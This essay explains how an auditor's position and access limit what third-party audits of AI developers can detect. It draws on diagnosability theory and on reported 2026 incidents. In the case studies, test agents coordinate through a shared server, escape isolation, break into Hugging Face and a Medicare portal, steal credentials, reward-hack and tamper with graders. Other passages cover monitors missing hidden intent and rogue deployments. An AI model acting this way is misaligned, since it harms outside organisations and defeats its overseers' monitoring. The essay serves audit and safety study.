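# How an auditor's position and access determine what a third-party audit can detect

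## What an audit detects and why the auditor's position matters

A third-party audit is an examination of an organisation or system, by people who neither work for it nor buy from it, to check claims or find failures. Accountants audit company books, inspectors audit reactors, and a small but growing group of outsiders now audits the companies that develop AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) splits the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. The paper reserves the word "audit" for work that rests on non-public information. Under the broader definition above, an outsider with access only to the public product can also carry out an audit.

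Suppose a developer has released a chat model and is internally testing an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps through software tools. During one test, the agent abandons its task and tampers with the program that scores it. An outside tester with an account on the public service can't detect this, however many questions they send the released model, because its answers don't depend on what the agent did. The tester might provoke similar conduct from the released model if the two are closely related, but that would only be evidence of a tendency. The evidence that the event took place is in the developer's logs. Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, or give versions with fewer guardrails only to certain customers.

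An auditor's position is the point from which they observe, which is the public interface here and the internal logs or training records in other audits. Access is what the auditor may query, read, run, copy or ask at that position. Coverage is whether the auditor may examine the evidence a failure leaves. Auditors who cannot read everything take a sample from a list called the sampling frame. If the developer leaves a test run off the list, the auditor cannot select it. Detection power is the probability that an audit reports a failure of a stated kind and size if that failure exists. It depends on the failure, so the same audit may be very likely to detect that a model often gives dangerous medical advice but have no chance of detecting that the model was stolen.

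### The stages of a developer's work

A developer starts work on a model by collecting and filtering text, code, images and records of people doing tasks. In training, software adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, first until the model predicts the data well and then until it behaves as the developer wants. Testing measures what the model can do and how it behaves. During or after testing, staff use the model on the company's own code and research, sometimes long before any customer sees it. The developer then releases the model to the public or to selected customers, and monitoring tracks what happens afterwards. A developer's internal pipeline is the training, testing and internal use that happen inside the company before or apart from public release.

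Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a deployed system rarely consists of one model, and that the fault may lie in how the developer collected the data or joined the parts together, which a test of the model alone would miss. They also argue that no single actor sees everything. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and ordinary users encounter behaviour that may never come up in a controlled test, so an auditor inside the company may still miss problems that people outside it find.

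### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for access to AI systems come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added the category of outside-the-box access.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test questions; search for inputs that produce harmful outputs |
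| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Use those probabilities to guide the search |
| White-box | Full weights and internal activations (the intermediate values the model computes) | Trace the mechanisms behind a behaviour; train the model further to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, source code, internal test results, documents, staff | Check the data and methods; aim the other tests better |

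Grey-box access includes everything black-box access allows, and white-box access includes both, so an auditor with the weights can do whatever an auditor with a chat window can do. Outside-the-box access, which covers materials such as the training data and code, is separate. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an auditor with only the training data and code cannot query the model, and an auditor with only the weights cannot inspect the training data. The later discussion of how much of the model to examine covers experiments on how much each kind of access adds.

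Papers differ mostly in how they define "grey-box" access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) follows Casper and colleagues' definitions of the other three kinds. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples, as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) departs furthest from their definitions, giving a grey-box investigator the operating logs, the prompts and the records of an agent's tool calls, but not the weights. An auditor with these records from the developer's test environment could find the agent that tampered with its scorer, but an auditor with only output probabilities could not. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "grey-box"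 unless they also know which items the auditor received.

An auditor's job title doesn't determine its access either. Vadlamani and colleagues list regulators as having grey-box or white-box access, while the forensics paper treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. Both can be right, since the same regulator may get different material in different cases.

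Deeper access to a model does not change the auditor's position. Running a model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so an auditor with a complete copy sees the same weights whether or not the model, running as an agent, tampered with its scorer during a particular run. If the developer then trained the model on that run, the weights would differ slightly, but the auditor might still be unable to identify the tampering from them. The transcript of the run, meaning the recorded actions, messages and, where available, reasoning text, might settle the question in a few minutes.

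### When observations cannot separate two cases

If a system with a failure and a system without it produce the same observations at the auditor's position, no analysis of those observations can distinguish the two. All the examples so far follow from this principle.

To put this formally, let O stand for everything the auditor observes. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of O when the failure is present and P₀ the distribution when it is absent. Any method of analysis, whether a statistical test or an expert's judgement, amounts to a rule d that turns O into a verdict. If P₁ = P₀, then for every rule d

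P₁(d gives "failure") = P₀(d gives "failure").

The rate of correct alarms equals the rate of false ones. An auditor in this situation who catches 30% of failing systems also flags 30% of sound ones, and can avoid false alarms entirely only by never catching a failing system. Better software or a more skilled analyst doesn't make the two rates differ. A clean verdict doesn't change the odds of a failure.

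Real cases are often less absolute, because the failure shifts the observations a little. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, applies the standard mathematics for this to AI testing. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ assign to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. If failure and no failure are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach is

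½ × (1 − TV).

A distance of 1 allows a perfect verdict, a distance of 0.5 allows an error rate of one in four, and a distance of 0 allows nothing better than chance. Srivastava also shows that after m independent queries the distance is at most 1 − (1 − TV)^m. When TV is 0, this bound is 0 for every m, which is why the auditor in the tampering case learns no more from ten million questions to the released model than from a thousand. When TV is above 0, further queries can help, so it makes sense to consider how many to run.

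Even from the right position, an auditor who tests the wrong inputs can fail to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If the test data had contained no snow, a car that copes with snow and a car that crashes in it could have produced identical test records.

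### Diagnosability

*Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) introduced an exact version of the principle in control engineering. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the work to a practical problem, faults in heating and ventilation equipment. A valve sticks or a pump fails somewhere hard to reach, and no sensor detects the fault directly. In the heating system the engineers first analysed, the only sensors measured the flow at the heating coil and the pressure at the pump. They wanted to know whether someone who read only those sensors, and who knew how the system could behave, could infer the fault. A fault is diagnosable if the observer can detect every occurrence of it with certainty within a bounded number of events after it happens.

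An example from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, is small enough to follow by hand. At each step a system can show p, a sign of ordinary activity, or r, a later visible sign. It can also commit an error e, which the observer cannot see. Here are two systems, each with one fault-free path and one faulty path, over five steps:

| System | Path | What happens | What the observer sees |
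|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fault-free | p, p, p, p, p | p, p, p, p, p |
| A | Faulty | p, p with e, p, p, p | p, p, p, p, p |
| B | Fault-free | p, p, p, p, p | p, p, p, p, p |
| B | Faulty | p, p with e, p, r, r | p, p, p, r, r |

In system A, the right-hand entries match however long the observer waits, so the error is not diagnosable. In system B, the observer also cannot see the error when it happens, but r appears two steps later. Because r never appears on a fault-free path, the observer then knows that an error occurred. For the agent in the developer's test environment, p could be normal service at the public interface and e could be the tampering. If company rules required an incident notice to the auditor after every instance of tampering, that notice would be r.

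*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) gives the general condition for diagnosability. A system is not diagnosable exactly when, for every delay, some faulty path that has run at least that long past the fault produces the same observations as some fault-free path. One such pair for each delay is enough to rule out any method of diagnosis.

Bollig adds two variations that matter for audits. In one, the step with the error shows the observer nothing, where a fault-free system would have shown p. An observer who counts steps notices the gap, as an auditor can notice a missing number in a series of log entries. In the other, r always follows the error, but there is no limit on how long it takes. The observer will eventually detect the error, but an audit of any fixed length can end before r appears.

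The engineers' tests for diagnosability need a model of every path the system can take. No auditor has such a model of an AI company, so auditors can't use the theorem to certify an audit plan. The test is still a useful exercise on paper. The auditor writes the faulty path and the fault-free path side by side and looks for the first record, at the proposed position, that differs between them. If no record differs, the plan needs another position or a new record.

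Computer security researchers try to make secret events opaque, meaning that an observer can never be sure they happened. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability. An AI developer has good reasons to keep outsiders from inferring its trade secrets, but the measures that achieve this can hide failures from auditors just as well.

### Three factors of detection power

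For an audit to detect a failure, the evidence has to lie within reach, the auditor has to find it there, and the finding has to get into the report. This gives

detection power = coverage × probability of finding given coverage × probability of reporting given finding.

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so multiplying them does not assume that they are independent. Coverage is either 0 or 1 for a single known failure, but it can be a fraction for a class of possible failures. For example, if half of the likely cases of agent misconduct would leave evidence only in logs that the auditor is not allowed to read, coverage is 0.5.

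Take that 0.5, and suppose the auditor finds 95% of what is within reach and reports 90% of what turns up. Detection power is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.43. An audit that looks excellent to the people doing it misses more than half of the failures. Perfect tools, which would raise the probability of finding from 0.95 to 1, bring the total only to 0.45. Raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.75 brings it to about 0.64. With zero coverage the product is zero whatever the other factors are. (A lucky accusation without evidence does not count as a detection here, which is why the figure is zero and not the coin-toss rate. For the same reason, a figure for detection power should come with the rate of false alarms, or an auditor could score well by condemning everyone.)

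Financial auditors already separate coverage from finding. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees company auditors in the United States, describes errors unrelated to sample size in its audit-sampling standard, *AS 2315*. For example, an auditor who confirms every recorded receivable (money a customer owes the company) with the customer will not find a debt that the company never recorded. This is a failure of coverage, because the unrecorded debt is missing from the sampling frame. The standard also notes that auditors may examine a document containing a misstatement and fail to recognise it, which lowers the probability of finding but does not change coverage.

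Reporting is easy to overlook because it depends more on the contract than on any technique. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers who give outsiders non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated terms that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If an auditor finds the tampered score but isn't allowed to publish it, the probability of reporting to the public is near zero, even if the developer's board reads the full findings.

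## Listing failures and the places where they leave evidence

Detection power is always specific to a particular failure, so an auditor planning an audit first needs a list of failures. For each one, the auditor notes where it first leaves evidence and when that evidence appears. A position that reveals a failure only months later may still be worth having, but the auditor should know about the delay before accepting the position.

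Auditors in other industries have a routine for listing possible failures, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adapt to AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The paper covers internal audit, a department that reports to the company's own board, but an outside auditor can follow the same steps. The auditor starts from a harm, such as a catastrophic cyberattack carried out with the developer's model, traces the routes by which it could happen, and breaks each route into steps. Controls along these routes should stop the harm, and they produce records. For the cyberattack, the controls include the test of the model's hacking ability, the classifier (a program that screens the model's answers), monitoring after release, and the decision whether to release the model.

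A company can also delete evidence under its ordinary retention rules before investigators ask for it. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical audit finding in which this happened to the conversations around an incident. If a developer deletes records on a schedule, the list should include the deletion date.

### Eleven failures and six positions

In the table below, "first" marks the position where evidence normally appears earliest, and is followed by the time it appears. "Later" means an auditor in that position can also establish the failure, but after some delay. "Clue" means the auditor can learn that the failure is possible or likely, but not that it happened. Security logs here include records of configuration changes, and training and test records include each model's version history. The entries are judgements about a typical developer, so an auditor should redo them for each company.

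| Failure | Public interface | Pre-release model access | Internal transcripts | Network and security logs | Training and test records | Staff and governance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised dangerous capability | Clue | First, once a version can run | Later | No | Later | No |
| Biased outputs | Later | Later | Later | No | First, in interim tests during training | Clue |
| Hidden objective | Clue | Clue | Clue | No | First, when training instils it | Clue |
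| Training that rewards cheating | Clue | Clue | First, during the training run | No | Later | No |
| Omitted test results | No | Clue | Later | No | First, when a logged test is missing from the report | Later |
| Agents reaching outside systems during tests | No | Clue | First, during the run | First, during the run | Later | Later |
| Misuse by customers | Clue | Clue | First, during the customer's session | Later | No | Later |
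| Stolen weights | No | No | No | First, during the copying | No | Later |
| Safeguard switched off | Later | No | Later | First, at the configuration change | Clue | Later |
| Changed model behind the same name | Later | No | Clue | No | First, when the new version goes live | Later |
| Safety decision overruled | No | No | No | No | Clue | First, at the decision |

The public interface is never the first place a failure leaves evidence. An auditor with access to only the public interface and the pre-release model can establish four of the eleven failures: a dangerous capability, biased outputs, a switched-off safeguard and a changed model. The same auditor can find clues to five more, but nothing on stolen weights or an overruled decision.

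A developer that omits bad results may leave little evidence of the omission in the results it publishes. An auditor who repeats the published tests may get exactly the published numbers and never learn that the developer ran other tests with worse results. Someone can detect the omission only by comparing the report with a complete list of runs. To detect whether a developer changed a model after safety testing, Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check that the version in service is the one the developer tested. An outsider who repeats the same questions every week can also notice a change, but only after customers have been using the new version for a while.

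The row on cheating distinguishes scores from transcripts. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In its technical report on an incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it, though it could test inputs on the hidden original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the code into its answer and received a positive reward, which strengthened the behaviour. An auditor reading only the scores would have counted this as a success. OpenAI found cases like this by reviewing the models' reasoning text, and found that cheating had become more common as training went on.

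### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. The published accounts are detailed enough to check the table's row on agents that reach outside systems.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | From what evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave each other messages on an internal server and reach the internet | 12 May (first message) | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Agents' activity in the research environment | About 2 weeks |
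| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face's own investigation; then stolen credentials in files the agents had stored | Up to 5 days; 9 days |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | Retrospective review of agent runs | 54 days, and 30 more before OpenAI told the agency |
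| Claude models break into three organisations | April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Review of 141,006 test runs | About 3 months |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to another outside system | January | Anthropic, August | Transcripts that the first review missed | About 7 months |

In the Hugging Face case, transcripts contained evidence two months before the break-in. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments, where they could fetch software packages from a server, Artifactory, without contacting the internet directly. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that it couldn't open, and it tried to trick Artifactory into reaching outside resources for it. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were reaching the internet through a flaw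 in the server. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

The next evidence came from security logs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan of the network for open connections. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and noted that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had made the server unavailable, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the flaw, but the leaders of incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July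 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led responders to files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced in its own response. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI went a week without knowing its agents were responsible.

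Limited access doesn't fully explain this delay, because people at OpenAI had seen relevant evidence on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. An outside auditor who read the security team's incident records at the end of June, two weeks before the break-in, would probably have found the message board, the test behind it and the advice to let the test continue. OpenAI had also been monitoring this kind of research work less closely than its internal coding agents. It estimates that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

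In the Medicare case, the evidence went unread. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account based on documents released to the Australian parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was on the receiving end of the connection and did not notice the break-in. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

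OpenAI found the break-in during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they took almost 36 hours to start dealing with it.

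Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 of those days, because OpenAI already knew about the breach for the other 30. An auditor with access to the company's incident records could have learned of the breach from mid-August, while one who relied on published material would have had to wait until the Australian government announced it in late September. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, with six reports attached, but Tom's Hardware noted that the Medicare case didn't appear to be among them.

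Anthropic's cases came from a mistake in setting up a test. Irregular, an outside firm, had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports three incidents, in six runs, out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Two of the three organisations had not detected anything before Anthropic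 contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The transcripts had been available for up to three months before anyone checked them for break-ins.

The review was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the original search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident from January. Reading the first 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it, because it was not among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for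 signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, although Anthropic already knew how to recognise them.

### What a pre-release model test could have found

Testing the models before release could have found the tendency behind each of these incidents. For example, an auditor could give an agent a task it cannot complete, leave open an unauthorised route to the answer, and watch whether the agent takes it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. At that ratio, an outside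 tester who received the product version would need more than 100 times as many runs to see as many break-ins.

Evidence of a tendency would not have revealed the attacks themselves, and whether a tester found such evidence would have depended largely on which model they received. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit that begins when a company prepares a release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part, and testing it might have given some warning.

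A pre-release test would have helped less with Anthropic's incidents. It could have shown that Opus 4.7 sometimes continued an attack after recognising that its target was probably real. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped at that point. But the open connection was on Irregular's test machines, and Claude's behaviour in a correctly isolated test would not have revealed it. An auditor could have found the fault by trying to load an outside web page from one of those machines. According to Hamit, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

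All of these break-ins happened while a developer was testing its models. An auditor who received only the test scores, which measured the model's hacking ability, would have had no reason to suspect that the test had harmed anyone.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one part of a company and draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. The finding about the part can still be correct. They describe four ways this happens, and the events at OpenAI illustrate all of them.

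An auditor might examine only the most visible of a company's many systems, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A favourable audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 might have been accurate, but it would have provided no evidence about the research prototype.

Configuration drift is a difference between the set-up the auditor tested and the one in use. The model's weights may stay the same while someone changes its instructions, filters or tools. The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's later test shows how much the set-up can matter, although the two set-ups in that case existed side by side, so the difference did not come from drift.

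A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. OpenAI gave each agent an isolated environment and a controlled way to fetch software, but the agents shared credentials for the same server and could use it to exchange messages. An auditor who inspected the environments one at a time would not have discovered this.

The fourth way is that a company may secure its public service well and its research systems poorly. Brundage and colleagues mainly have in mind thieves who copy a model's weights and use them without the public safeguards. At OpenAI, the intruders were the company's own agents. On 19 July they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data, so an audit confined to customer-facing systems could have found no problems that day.

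As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose treating the company as the main unit of analysis. Auditors would examine its models, systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware is included because even an unannounced large training run uses chips, and a company that can't account for its chips may not know everything it is running.

This is a lot to ask of current audits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, an auditor typically spends a few weeks with access to several versions of a model and limited internal information. Auditors receive samples of training and testing logs, and information on past incidents, only at the second level, which takes months. An auditor at the lowest level would normally not have received the records that contained the early evidence in the Hugging Face case. A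 narrow audit can still be useful if its report states what the auditor assumed about everything outside its scope, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

### Model-level, system-level and governance-level scope

A good defence of model tests is that they measure what a model can do more directly than anything else. Gomez and colleagues make this argument while comparing three audit scopes. Their ratings of cost and durability are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

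| Scope | What the auditor examines | What stays unknown | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Capabilities and behaviour, including whether safeguards on outputs resist attack | Whether anyone could steal the weights; how the company would respond to an incident | Fast | High |
| System-level | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | How dangerous the model is without these controls | At a medium rate | Medium |
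| Governance-level | Who decides, who can object, and whether the board oversees the decisions | Whether the technical controls work | Slowly | Low |

A model-level audit examines the source of the risk, and a dangerous capability that it uncovers matters wherever the company uses that model. Measuring the model is also necessary for knowing how strong the other controls need to be. System-level auditors can establish whether a company would notice a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance auditors are even further removed from the model. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach but had left a known vulnerability unpatched.

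The argument holds for capability, which is why pre-release access comes first in that row of the table of failures, but it does not apply to most of the other rows. Gomez and colleagues themselves point out that model-level controls do not protect against weight theft, and that auditing every version may be infeasible when a developer rapidly changes its unreleased models. They conclude that the broader scopes give more durable coverage as safety comes to depend on how the organisation controls its models.

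The events of July cast some doubt on how "durable" system-level findings are. Gomez and colleagues expect them to last longer because companies change their infrastructure deliberately, whereas attackers constantly look for new ways around a model's safeguards. But at OpenAI the attackers were inside the infrastructure. The company brought its rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than two days later. If an auditor had checked the repairs on the 6th and found the old flaw closed, the finding would have been correct but of little use by the 8th. Where capable agents run inside a system, its controls may need checking about as often as the model does.

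Model tests can mislead even about capability. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents also tampered with their outputs and message logs so that the automatic grader would accept their solutions as honest. A high score on such a test could reflect skill at the intended task or at deceiving the grader, and the auditor would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

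## Choosing a position: outside tester, document reviewer or embedded evaluator

Working more closely with a developer takes an auditor more time and staff, and usually brings conditions on what the auditor may publish. Since 2025, the evaluation organisation METR has tested models before and after public release, reviewed developers' risk reports, assessed whole companies and sent staff to work inside them. Because the auditor is much the same in each case, METR's record allows a rough comparison of these positions.

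### Testing the public product

An outside tester needs only an account and a budget. The developer has no say over the report, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models this way on abilities relevant to AI research. Eleven people contributed, so outside testing can take a lot of work.

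An outside tester sees only what the developer has released, which can be months behind what its staff are using. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about during an assessment in autumn 2026. Anthropic had finished training the first of them in July.

The system card, or technical document, that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), explained that it had included data from unreleased models. The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's figure. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cares more about how the rate changed over time. In thezvi's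 view, the unreleased models rule out a reading that public models alone would allow, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

### Testing a model before release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) could query it for 10 business days through an API, which let the testers run the model from their own software. They used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest in AI research and development. They wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Test scores are fairly direct evidence on the first question but only indirect evidence on the second, which concerns what happened inside the company.

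METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds, and it took no view on the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intends. Two weeks of this kind of access can still be very useful to an auditor who wants to know if a model has a dangerous capability, because the developer has time to delay the release if the result is bad.

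Testing the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, comes too late to catch failures during development. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, gives three reasons: some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the procedures and controls around the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the attack supports the conclusion, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

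### Reviewing a developer's own risk report

Some developers now write risk reports, in which they argue from evidence that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A document reviewer receives the report, often without the redactions in the public version, and some of the supporting material. The reviewer can also ask questions, which mattered more than the documents in METR's first review of this kind.

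METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. The argument covered nine routes to harm, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. The reviewers received the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous the model was. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its reasoning text. A model penalised this way might learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text, and a monitor reading it would then miss them.

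Anthropic first indicated that training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could bring this out without the training records because it asked a precise question and people with the records looked again and answered honestly.

METR had few ways to check Anthropic's answers itself. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. By publication the reviewers had managed one interview, in which they noticed no substantial inconsistencies. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4, although those estimates were material to the argument about Opus 4's abilities. The review took about two months,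 from 20 August to late October. METR agreed that the risk was low, and its list of significant problems fell from six to three and of minor ones from 17 to nine during the review, partly because Anthropic corrected its report.

Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public evidence in its section on the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this evidence as internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey on how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. The survey was small and vaguely framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The reviewers wrote that they would probably have rejected the conclusion if forced to rely on the report. They accepted it because METR's own tests of the model supported the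 same conclusion, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Without those tests, a reviewer who had only the documents might have raised a false alarm.

Reviewers can also discover that the public and private versions of a report leave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's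 early warning threshold. By then METR had much more information than the report contained, because it was also conducting a longer assessment inside the company.

Even an unredacted risk report leaves out what the company has not noticed. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Neither the company nor METR yet knew of the January incident involving an early version of that model. In 2025, the reviewers had recommended that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, since the reliability of a statement that nobody has found any depends on how thoroughly people have looked.

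### Assessing the whole company

In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR prepared a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. It did not tie the exercise to any product release.

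METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considers the agents' means (what harmful things they were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would hold up well against security measures and monitoring. It expected making such a robust deployment to become easier for agents over the following months.

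A tester of public models could not have reached this conclusion, because two of its three parts depend on what the agents do internally and how closely anyone watches them. But means, motive and opportunity show only what could happen. To learn whether any agent had actually started such a deployment, an auditor would have to search the companies' logs. The assessment also covered only one month, and by the time METR published it on 19 May, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for a week.

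METR went deeper in its next assessment, which covered only Anthropic and focused mainly on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews. The staff time comes to roughly half a working year for one person.

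In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the rate of improvement was about twice the earlier one, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The assessors write that much of the evidence they saw, and later had to leave out at Anthropic's request, had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also unsure how to read it. Access let the auditors see more evidence here, but helped them much less in interpreting it.

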